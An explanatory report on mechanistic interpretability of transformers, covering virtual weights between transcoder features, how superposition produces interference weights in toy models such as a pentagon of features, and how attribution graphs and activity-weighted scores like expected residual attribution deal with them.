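# Reading circuits from a transformer's virtual weights when its features are in superposition

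## Features, the residual stream and virtual weights

A virtual weight is the fixed strength of the direct connection between two parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Virtual weights are not among the model's parameters, so researchers compute them by multiplying together the parameters that lie between the two parts. They use these weights to find circuits, groups of connected parts that together perform a recognisable task, such as completing a surname or adding two numbers.

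The field that looks for circuits is called mechanistic interpretability. Nobody writes the algorithms inside a language model. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and those numbers come with no comments or variable names. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the idea of virtual weights in transformers, compares mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

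### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own list of numbers, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. This vector has a few hundred dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

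"Reading" and "writing" have exact meanings here. A component reads by multiplying the residual vector by a matrix of input weights. It writes by multiplying its result by a matrix of output weights and adding the product to the stream. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth its value is a plain sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A standard layer adds to it twice:

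stream after attention = stream before + sum of the attention heads' outputs

stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP(stream after attention)

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head has two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") uses the residual vectors at two positions to compute a score for the pair. Softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive shares that add up to one and set how much the head takes from each earlier position. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") is a fixed matrix that determines what the head takes and in which direction it writes this at the new position. Elhage and colleagues used this split in a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. The second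 run is linear if the model has only attention layers and we ignore the normalisation that most real models apply.

The other half of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a weight matrix to produce the inputs to a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second weight matrix maps the results back to the stream's dimensions, and the MLP adds them to the stream. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and have been the hardest part for interpretability researchers to understand.

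After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual vector into one logit, or score, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A rise of 0.01 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability on the right token has fallen by about 1%.

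### Circuits, and the trouble with neurons

The word "circuit" comes from earlier work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weighted edges between them. In the vision model InceptionV1, they found neurons that detect curves at particular angles and a neuron that detects cars. The car neuron's weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The positive weights from simpler curve detectors to a curve neuron form the shape of its curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The researchers could interpret these weights once they knew what the neurons on both ends represented. They could also set a curve detector's weights by hand and get a detector that behaved much like the original.

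That only works when each neuron stands for one thing, and many do not. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 possible connections, and there is no way to read them separately.

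The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Most features are absent most of the time, so overlapping directions seldom interfere with each other. Olah and colleagues saw superposition in InceptionV1, where the next layer spreads the car detector's signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A later layer can still tell cars from dogs, provided that the two rarely appear together.

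Bricken and colleagues give a second cause of polysemantic neurons, separate from superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the data contain four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8 nats. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

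So most researchers moved to a different unit of analysis, the feature. In this report, a feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a unit of a learned dictionary, that responds to one recognisable property of the input. To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength, drawn from a very long list called the dictionary. The best-known version of this method is the sparse autoencoder, which tries to reconstruct each vector from a handful of active features.

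### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features before and after an MLP layer, but doesn't show how the layer computes the later features from the earlier ones. Each feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an earlier feature's effect on a later one depends on the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature activated a later feature, but we couldn't infer from it whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether there are sentences where the Polish feature is active and the later one stays off.

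Their answer is the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active substitute for an MLP layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. It works in two steps:

activations = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · activations + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and the b terms are constants. Each feature has one row of W_enc, its encoder vector, and one column of W_dec, its decoder vector. The encoder vector determines what the feature reads. Its inner product with x, plus a constant, is the feature's activation if the total is positive; otherwise the activation is zero. The feature writes its decoder vector multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most features at zero on any given token.

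Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one of these models, they judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. This difference is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size, but matching the autoencoder was enough because the transcoder also provides a path through the MLP.

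*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The reconstructed MLP output at layer 7, for example, is the sum of what all features in layers 1 to 7 write there. This design is meant to shorten circuits, because models often strengthen the same signal over several layers. On an analogy prompt that ended with "Copenhagen", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer.

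A substitute that skips steps the model takes may not compute things the way the model does. It is also an imperfect copy. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts.

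The case against neurons may also have been overstated. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many features, each with an encoder and decoder that align with the same MLP neuron. These features are a minority of each dictionary but account for about half or more of all feature activations in the late layers of most of the models. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, though they were still mixed across their wider range. Features that match no neuron also varied more between training runs. Every virtual weight between features depends on which features the dictionary contains, so this is a reason to treat the choice of units as unsettled.

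### The virtual weight

With encoders and decoders in hand, the connection between two features takes a few lines to derive. Let an early feature, the source, have decoder vector d and activation a on some token. It adds the vector a × d to the residual stream. Later layers add vectors of their own, but addition leaves the source's contribution intact. Further on, another feature, the target, takes the inner product of its encoder vector e with the whole stream. The inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, so the source's share of the target's input is (a × d) · e, which equals a × (d · e). The activation a depends on the text. The other factor does not, and it is the virtual weight:

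V = d · e

For example, in a residual stream with three dimensions, a source with d = (1, 2, 0) and a target with e = (3, −1, 1) have a virtual weight of V = 1×3 + 2×(−1) + 0×1 = 1. When the source has an activation of 4, it adds 4 to the target's input, and when its activation is 0, it adds nothing. The source writes most strongly along the second dimension, but the target reads that dimension with a negative sign, so its contribution of −2 cancels most of the 3 from the first dimension. If V were negative, the source would inhibit the target. Whether the target fires depends on the sum of all its inputs and on its threshold.

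For a cross-layer transcoder the source has several decoders, and the ones that count are those that write before the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up the decoders from the source's own layer to the last layer before the target's, and take the inner product of that sum with e:

V = (d at source layer + … + d at last layer before target) · e

If the source above is in layer 3 and the target is in layer 5, the sum includes the decoders for layers 3 and 4. Suppose the layer-3 decoder is still (1, 2, 0) and the layer-4 decoder is (0, 1, 2). Their sum is (1, 3, 2), and V rises from 1 to 2.

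The same method works for the model's input and output. Replacing d with a token's embedding makes V the direct effect of that token on a feature. Replacing e with a token's row of the unembedding matrix makes V the feature's direct effect on that token's logit. Dunefsky and colleagues used token embeddings to study a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The five tokens with the highest weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, they could tell that the feature was for mostly Polish surnames without running the model on any text.

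V covers only the direct path through the residual stream at one token position. A source can also reach a target through an attention head. Placing the head's OV matrix between d and e gives the virtual weight for that path, but the attention pattern scales it by an amount that depends on the text. A source can also act through intermediate features, in which case the path is a series of virtual weights with a threshold at each step. A smaller complication is that most transformers rescale the residual vector before each read by an amount that varies with the input, so V is constant only up to that scaling.

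Olah and colleagues already had a formula of this kind in 2020, for directions in adjacent layers of a vision model. Elhage and colleagues saw that the layers need not be adjacent in a transformer, because the residual stream connects each layer to every later one. They multiplied the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another and called the result virtual weights. In the simplest case, a model with no layers, the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices, W_U W_E, fully describes the model as a table of how strongly each token predicts each possible next token. At best, this table records which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

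In the tables for a model with one attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could read patterns such as "keep … in mind", where a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". The tables also show mistakes. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its separate QK and OV circuits cannot represent the three-way combination. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Tokens were also the only endpoints they could read. They made little progress with MLP layers, and because they had no way to extract features, they relied on summary statistics, mainly the eigenvalues of the multiplied-out matrices, to judge whether a head was copying.

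Olah restated these results in terms of features in an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The OV circuit of a copying head maps a feature X to a "say X" feature, which promotes the outputs that X responds to. A previous-token head maps X to "the previous token was X". An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Its QK circuit matches X at the current position with "the previous token was X" at an earlier one. All of these should be close to diagonal when written as feature-to-feature tables, and the positive eigenvalues reported in 2021 were an indirect sign of that.

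V is appealing because it is the same on every input. An attribution graph, the main alternative, shows which active features influenced which others on one prompt, so each new prompt needs a new graph. A full set of virtual weights, together with the rules for attention and thresholds, would cover every prompt, including untested ones. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) begin *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* with the hope of reading a network this way, like a computer program in which a line of code means the same thing whenever it runs.

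The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so encoders and decoders overlap, and d · e can be large even for two unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting connections interference weights and suspect that they are the main obstacle to understanding a whole model through its circuits.

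## How superposition creates connections that no computation needs

Interference weights are a side effect of how a network stores its features, and a model with five features and two dimensions is enough to produce them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small models to find out whether a network can hold more features than it has dimensions. The input, x, is a list of invented features. On each input a feature is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a shorter vector, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

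h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the model writes one feature. Wᵀ is the transpose of W, so the model reads each feature along the direction it was written in. The vector b holds one bias per feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

Without the ReLU, this model never benefits from superposition, so it keeps only the most important features, one for each dimension. With the ReLU, it behaves the same way if features are nearly always active, but as they become rarer, it learns to represent more of them, in directions that are not orthogonal.

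A model can store two features in one dimension by writing the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and reading them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both outputs are right unless the two features are active together, in which case they cancel. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1. If each is active with probability p, the error is p when the model keeps one feature and drops the other, and 2p² when it stores both. At p = 0.05, those errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Storing both depends on the ReLU because, when only the first feature is active, the raw reading for the second is −1, which the ReLU changes to the correct value, 0.

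### A pentagon of features

Elhage and colleagues were mainly studying how features are arranged. In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues read the same model as a circuit. Putting the two equations together gives

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and the matrix U = WᵀW has one entry for every pair of features. Each entry is the inner product of two feature directions. This is the virtual weight d · e, with one vector serving as both decoder and encoder. The model's task is to copy each feature to itself, so the ideal U has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

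For five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best solution that Elhage and colleagues found is a regular pentagon. They had to fit each model several times and keep the best run, because gradient descent works poorly in so small a space. Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon and give every direction a length of one. Neighbours are 72° apart, so the virtual weight between them is cos 72°, or 0.309. Features that are not neighbours are 144° apart, which gives −0.809. The row of U for feature 1 is therefore

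(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

where the ideal row would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. It adds 0.309 to the inputs of features 2 and 5, which should stay off. A bias of −0.309 on every feature cancels this exactly, but it also lowers feature 1's own output to 0.691. Features 3 and 4 receive −0.809 plus the bias, so the ReLU returns zero. Deleting the −0.809 weights would not change the output for this input, even though they are the largest unwanted weights in the model and not much smaller in magnitude than the wanted ones.

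The outputs for some other inputs are less tidy:

| Active features (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both active, each lowers the other's input by 0.809. With the bias of −0.309, each ends up at 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so neither fires. Feature 2, which lies between them, is absent from the input but receives 0.309 from each and fires at 0.309 after the bias. Geometrically, the vectors for features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter vector that points in the direction of feature 2. Two neighbouring features that are active together are recovered exactly, because the 0.309 each adds to the other cancels the bias.

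These errors persist through training because they are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and exactly two that are not neighbours are active on about 1%. For features with values of 0 or 1, the pentagon's expected squared error is about 0.044 per input. A model that reproduced two features perfectly and output zero for the other three would have an expected error of 0.15.

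The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained differ slightly from this one because training also adjusts the lengths of the arrows to make up for the bias. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a feature at full strength comes out at exactly 1, but one at half strength still comes out at 0.276 instead of 0.5.

The unwanted −0.809 weight from feature 3 to feature 1 harms the model. Deleting it makes no difference when either feature is active alone, but when both are active, it raises feature 1's output from 0 to 0.691 and reduces its squared error from 1 to about 0.095. The 0.309 weight from feature 1 to feature 2 helps when both features are active, by lifting feature 2 from 0.691 to 1, but hurts when features 1 and 3 are active, by contributing to the false signal. The benefit and the harm are equal on inputs with two active features of value 1. If neighbours occurred together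 more often than other pairs, the same weight would be useful. Whether a weight helps therefore depends on the data as well as on U.

### Why training cannot remove the overlaps

No training method could set the unwanted weights to zero and keep the others. All the weights in U pass through two dimensions, so its five rows are mixtures of the same two rows. The ideal matrix has five independent rows, so U cannot equal it. To set the weight between features 1 and 3 to zero, the model would have to turn one of their arrows, which would also change that arrow's weights to other features.

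Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap. For n vectors of length one in m dimensions, the squared inner products between different vectors, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to at least

n(n − m) / m

The proof is easiest to follow with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The diagonal of U contains 100 ones, so the eigenvalues of U add up to 100. At most 20 of them are nonzero, because there are only 20 dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when these 20 all equal 5, which gives 20 × 25 = 500. Because U is symmetric, this sum equals the sum of its squared entries. The diagonal contributes 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries must add up to at least 400. The root-mean-square size of those entries is therefore at least √(400 / 9,900), or about 0.20.

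For five unit vectors in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5. The pentagon meets it, so no other arrangement has less total overlap. The bound does not determine how the overlap is distributed. Elhage and colleagues often saw features divide into small groups, such as opposite pairs and triangles, whose members overlapped heavily with each other and not at all with features outside the group. They suspected that this neat geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

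Adding dimensions reduces the typical overlap between features only slowly. As the number of features grows, the lower bound on the root-mean-square overlap approaches 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. The one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has a 256-dimensional residual stream, in which 4,096 unit vectors have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.06. One overlap of that size is small next to a wanted weight of 1, but if 25 unrelated features are active together at full strength and their contributions to a target have random signs, those contributions typically add up to about 0.3.

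Transcoder features have separate directions for writing and reading, unlike the features in this toy model. Shi and colleagues show that better reading directions can reduce the error of a linear reconstruction, but in the evenly spread case they do so by shrinking everything, without removing the overlap. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the best reading directions divide every entry of U by five. The wanted weights fall from 1 to 0.2 and the typical unwanted weight from 0.20 to 0.04, so the ratio between them stays the same.

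### When the weights themselves overlap

Copying is an unusually simple task. Olah named the general problem weight superposition in a short note that Anthropic published in May 2023. Suppose two layers each have their own features, and an ideal set of weights computes the later features from the earlier ones. If both layers hold their features in superposition, the ideal weights must be compressed in the same way. In Olah's formula, the model's actual weight matrix is a sum over all the ideal weights, with each one spread across the directions of its source and target features.

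When we read the connection between two features from this matrix, we get the weight we were looking for plus a share of many others. An ideal weight from feature i to feature j leaks into the connection from k to l by this amount:

leak = ideal weight (i to j) × overlap (i with k) × overlap (j with l)

Suppose the ideal weight from i to j is 2, and k overlaps with i by 0.3, as l does with j. The connection from k to l then has a weight of 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18, even if k and l are unrelated. The connection from k to j has a weight of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because j's overlap with itself is 1. A strong useful connection therefore produces weaker connections between features that overlap with its input and output features. Even a perfect dictionary of features would not remove them, because the model itself compresses the features.

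Some of these leaks may help the model. If k and l also need a positive connection, the leak supplies part of it. Olah noticed that weights seemed able to interfere constructively in this way, but thought that overlap between features was always harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that overlap between features can help too. When features are rare and only weakly correlated, their overlap acts as noise that the ReLU has to filter out. When they are strongly correlated, a model can arrange them so that each feature's contribution to another reflects what they have in common, which strengthens the signal. This happened in models with few dimensions and in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and it grouped features with related meanings into clusters. An overlap between "Monday" and "Tuesday" features could therefore be a mistake or reflect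 something useful about text.

### The logit weights that prompted the idea

Researchers had already seen signs of interference weights in a language model. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights, and extracted features from both. They calculated the virtual weights from each feature to every token's logit, which they called logit weights, using an approximation of the normalisation step. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so they shifted each feature's logit weights to have a median of zero.

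For a feature that responds to Arabic script, a histogram of the logit weights has a large hump around zero and a small, separate one far to the right. The small hump consists of Arabic characters and fragments of the bytes that encode them. The second transformer had a matching feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the two features' logit weights against each other, the Arabic tokens formed a cluster with high weights in both models, while the much larger central cloud was comparatively uncorrelated. They proposed that the central weights were "weight interference". These weights would ideally all be zero, but superposition with other features makes that impossible.

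The comparison between seeds is good evidence for this, because two models trained on the same text should both learn a connection that helps predict that text. It isn't proof, because the two models' features were similar but not identical, and slight differences in feature direction would also change the small weights.

A feature for Hebrew had the same two humps, with Hebrew characters and fragments of them in the smaller one, so a cutoff between the humps would remove nearly all of the interference. A feature for base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, also had a second hump of typical base64 tokens, but the weights passed into it gradually. Tokens with some connection to base64 had weights in the same range as those that looked like interference.

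Bricken and colleagues had an explanation for the overlap that doesn't involve interference. Almost any short string of letters can appear in base64, and many such strings also have other uses. The token "fr" is a plausible piece of base64, but it is also an abbreviation for French, so the model may need only a modest weight for it. The colours in their histograms show how typical each token is of the feature's context, not whether its weight improves predictions. We can't tell from these plots alone how many of the weights in the shared range are interference.

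They also saw that a logit weight can overstate what a feature does. A feature might raise a token's logit only in contexts where other features make that token so unlikely that the increase has no practical effect. They ablated the Arabic feature on real text and confirmed that it raised the probability of Arabic tokens, but they did not check each connection separately.

### Toy models where the right answer is known

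Olah and colleagues returned to the 2022 design in their 2025 note because researchers know which connections the task requires in a toy model. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and to hold every claim with low confidence.

Their first model copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. U has 10,000 entries, but the task needs only the 100 on the diagonal. They stopped training early because this made the result look more like the language model. They then plotted a histogram of all 10,000 weights, coloured by how much ablating each one changed the loss. The histogram resembles the one for the Hebrew feature, but here the colours directly show which weights help.

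A second model, trained with a different random seed, reproduced the other pattern from 2023. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, and the interference weights in one model were independent of those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between the two models. The interference weights became more structured but still differed.

Fully trained models also show how much the structure depends on the data. When features were active 25% of the time, the interference weights clustered at 0.309 and −0.809, the cosines of the pentagon's 72° and 144° angles. When features were active only 0.1% of the time, the weights showed no clean geometry, but none exceeded a certain upper limit.

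None of this reproduces the base64 problem, because the copying model's real weights are easy to pick out by size. For a harder case, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated target:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

A is a matrix of random connections, and v is a constant of −0.1. The model compresses the input with one matrix, W_down, and expands it with another, W_up, so its virtual weights are U = W_up W_down. There are 128 features in 16 dimensions, each active 30% of the time. The features are divided into eight blocks of 16, and each feature connects only to features in its own block. Within a block, about one in ten possible connections has a nonzero weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, though the note elsewhere gives this share as one in two. At one in ten, about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights correspond to a connection in A.

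In this model the real and interference weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them. This shows that weight superposition can produce a mixture like the one suspected in the base64 feature, but not how common such mixtures are, because the settings were chosen to produce one. They were also chosen so that two training runs would give solutions that were neither identical nor completely different. A further goal, that these properties survive full training, was not met. The setting is also harsh, with an average of about 38 features active at once in a space of 16 dimensions.

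Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, later rebuilt the model from its description. After trying various other changes, they could reproduce the pattern consistently by freezing W_down and training only the expansion and the biases. The reproduction supports the general result, but freezing W_down weakens the comparison with a language model, whose training can move features apart when their overlap raises the loss.

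### Two definitions of an interference weight

So far we have called a connection "real" if the task needs it, and we know what the task needs only because someone designed the task. Olah and colleagues suggest two definitions that could in principle apply to any model.

One compares each weight with an ideal value:

interference = observed weight − ideal weight

The ideal weights are those the model would have without compression. To find them, we would give every pair of features its own independent weight and continue training until the weights stopped changing. By this definition, the unwanted connections in the unit-length pentagon have interference of 0.309 and −0.809, and the diagonal has none. A useful weight can also contain interference. If the ideal weight is 0.8 and compression has shrunk it to 0.5, the interference is −0.3.

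The other definition asks what the weight does to the loss:

ΔL = loss with the weight ablated − loss with the weight in place

Every weight counts as real if removing it makes the loss noticeably worse, and as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or improves it. The shrunken weight of 0.5 is real because the model does better with it. The pentagon's −0.809 weights are interference because removing them lowers the average error.

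The ideal-weight definition fits the intuition that compression has distorted an underlying circuit, but it is hard to apply because extra training may do more than remove the distortion. The uncompressed model has room to learn connections that the original never had. If more than one matrix can change, training may also alter the features. Features are rarely perfectly clean, so even the uncompressed model may gain slightly from keeping some interference. Olah and colleagues suggest a small penalty on the weights to discourage this.

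The loss definition needs no imaginary model, but it tests one weight at a time with everything else fixed. In the pentagon, removing a single 0.309 weight has no effect when one feature is active, because the bias has already cancelled it. But the bias is there only because of the 0.309 weights. Removing all of them and the bias together would raise an active feature's output from 0.691 to 1. A connection can therefore look harmless in this test and still belong to a group that makes the model's output less accurate.

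Turner, Wu and Batson adopt the loss definition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* because it lets them classify individual weights. They use it to identify interference weights in a trained transformer. The 2023 logit weights had only suggested that such weights exist.

### Cheaper ways to find them

Neither definition is practical for all the weights of a large model. Cross-layer transcoders already have tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions. Ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. The ideal-weight definition requires training a matrix of that size, and the loss definition requires a separate ablation for each entry. Both can still be applied to a small sample of weights, and the results could serve as a reference for testing methods that need less compute.

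Solving for the ideal weights directly resembles compressed sensing, the problem of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of measurements. The standard methods work if each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknown values. Olah's 2023 formula has this form, but the 2025 note gives a reason to doubt the formula.

A model might have to multiply each of two features by 2 while storing them in one dimension as +1 and −1. A single weight of 2 is enough, because it doubles h and the two ReLUs then pick out the positive and negative parts. But the formula adds the contributions of both ideal weights, giving 2 × (1 × 1) + 2 × (−1 × −1) = 4. In this case the compressed weight is more like the maximum of the two ideal weights than their sum, because the features share it. Olah and colleagues think their harder toy model contains partial sharing of this kind, though they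 could not find an equally simple example. If sharing is common in real models, methods that treat a network's weights as a sum of separate parts may divide them incorrectly.

The remaining option is to rank connections by something easy to calculate. Olah and colleagues tried the size of the virtual weight, how often the connection has an effect, and two versions of expected attribution, which combines the weight with how active its features are. They tested these rankings on the harder toy model, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first measured precision, the share of selected weights that are real, against recall, the share of real weights selected. But recall counts every real weight equally, although some matter far more than others. The results looked much more promising when they replaced recall with the sum of the loss effects of removing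 each selected weight. Because each weight is removed separately, this sum does not measure how the model would perform with only the selected weights left. Arora and colleagues later beat these rankings with a learned mask.

In all these tests the inputs were active independently, which is not true of text. In a further experiment, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features and activated two random features from only one set on each input. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This follows from the pentagon, where a −0.809 weight does harm only when both of its features are active. Features that never occur together can therefore have nearly opposite directions without doing harm, so some of the largest virtual weights in a model may connect features that are never active together.

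## Weighting connections by how often features are active together

Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer model with a transcoder feature that promotes the names of games. When they plotted this feature's largest virtual weights, the connections that made the most sense were to another feature for saying the name of a game and to one for ultimate frisbee. Many of the others led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link with games.

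To see whether this was typical, they sampled 1,000 features evenly across the layers from their attribution graphs for addition problems. They computed every virtual weight into or out of these features, ran about 150 million tokens through the model, and recorded which pairs of features were ever active together. Most of the smallest weights joined pairs that were never active together, but so did a significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, the largest one in a million. In a dictionary of 10 million features, 1,000 features have nearly 10 billion connections, so one in a million is still about 10,000.

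If two features are never active together on some text, a positive weight between them has no effect on that text. The weight adds nothing when the source is off. When the source is on, the weight raises the target's input, but not enough to reach the threshold, so the target would stay off without it too. This reasoning doesn't hold for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be what keeps the target off. Many large negative weights also joined features that were never active together, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that this isn't surprising even without interference.

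They call the result suggestive, not conclusive, because their sample may have missed the text where some of these connections matter. About 88 of the 10 million features in their largest dictionary are active on a typical token, so an average feature is active roughly 1,300 times in a sample of 150 million tokens. That is enough to reveal a connection that regularly helps switch its target on, but not one that matters only in a rare phrase. Two unrelated features of average frequency would have only about a 1% chance of being active together anywhere in that sample. So it is normal for a pair never to be active together, but odd for such a pair to have one of the largest weights in the model.

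### Attribution graphs

One way to avoid these connections is to describe the model's computation on a single prompt at a time. Olah and colleagues write that this was the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs.

To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on a prompt and record its attention patterns and the amounts by which it rescales the residual stream. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features and hold the recorded values fixed. At each layer and position, they also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the substitute gives exactly the model's output on this prompt. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the most likely next tokens. Each edge has the value

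edge = source's activation × weight from source to target

For two features at the same position, this weight includes V and any paths through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input. If two features are never active together, a connection between them with a weight of 2 does not appear in any graph, because at least one of the features is always missing.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence, they multiply the edges along each path from the node to the output, then add up the products. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and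 one in 500 edges.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The pruned graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from Jordan's name to features about basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". Ameisen and colleagues then tested paths like these by changing the features' activations in the original model, as a later section describes.

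A graph like this can help predict which features will be active on other prompts. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time as Dunefsky and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They note that, because virtual weights are fixed, we can largely expect a feature to be active on a new prompt if its main source is active again, unless other features now inhibit it. But the original graph doesn't show which features might inhibit it, because it includes only features that were active on the original prompt.

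Combining many graphs is also difficult because graphs of what looks like the same behaviour can have different nodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts.

Inactive features can also be part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question instead of declining, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but the graph leaves them out by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works only when someone already suspects what to compare.

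### Averaging over a body of text

The alternative is to keep the virtual weights and adjust each one according to how active its two features are on real text. Ameisen and colleagues describe two such scores. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

ERA = V × E[1(target active) × a_source]

Here a_source is the source's activation, E is the average over all tokens, and 1(target active) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average amount that the source adds to the target's input, with tokens on which the target is inactive counted as zero.

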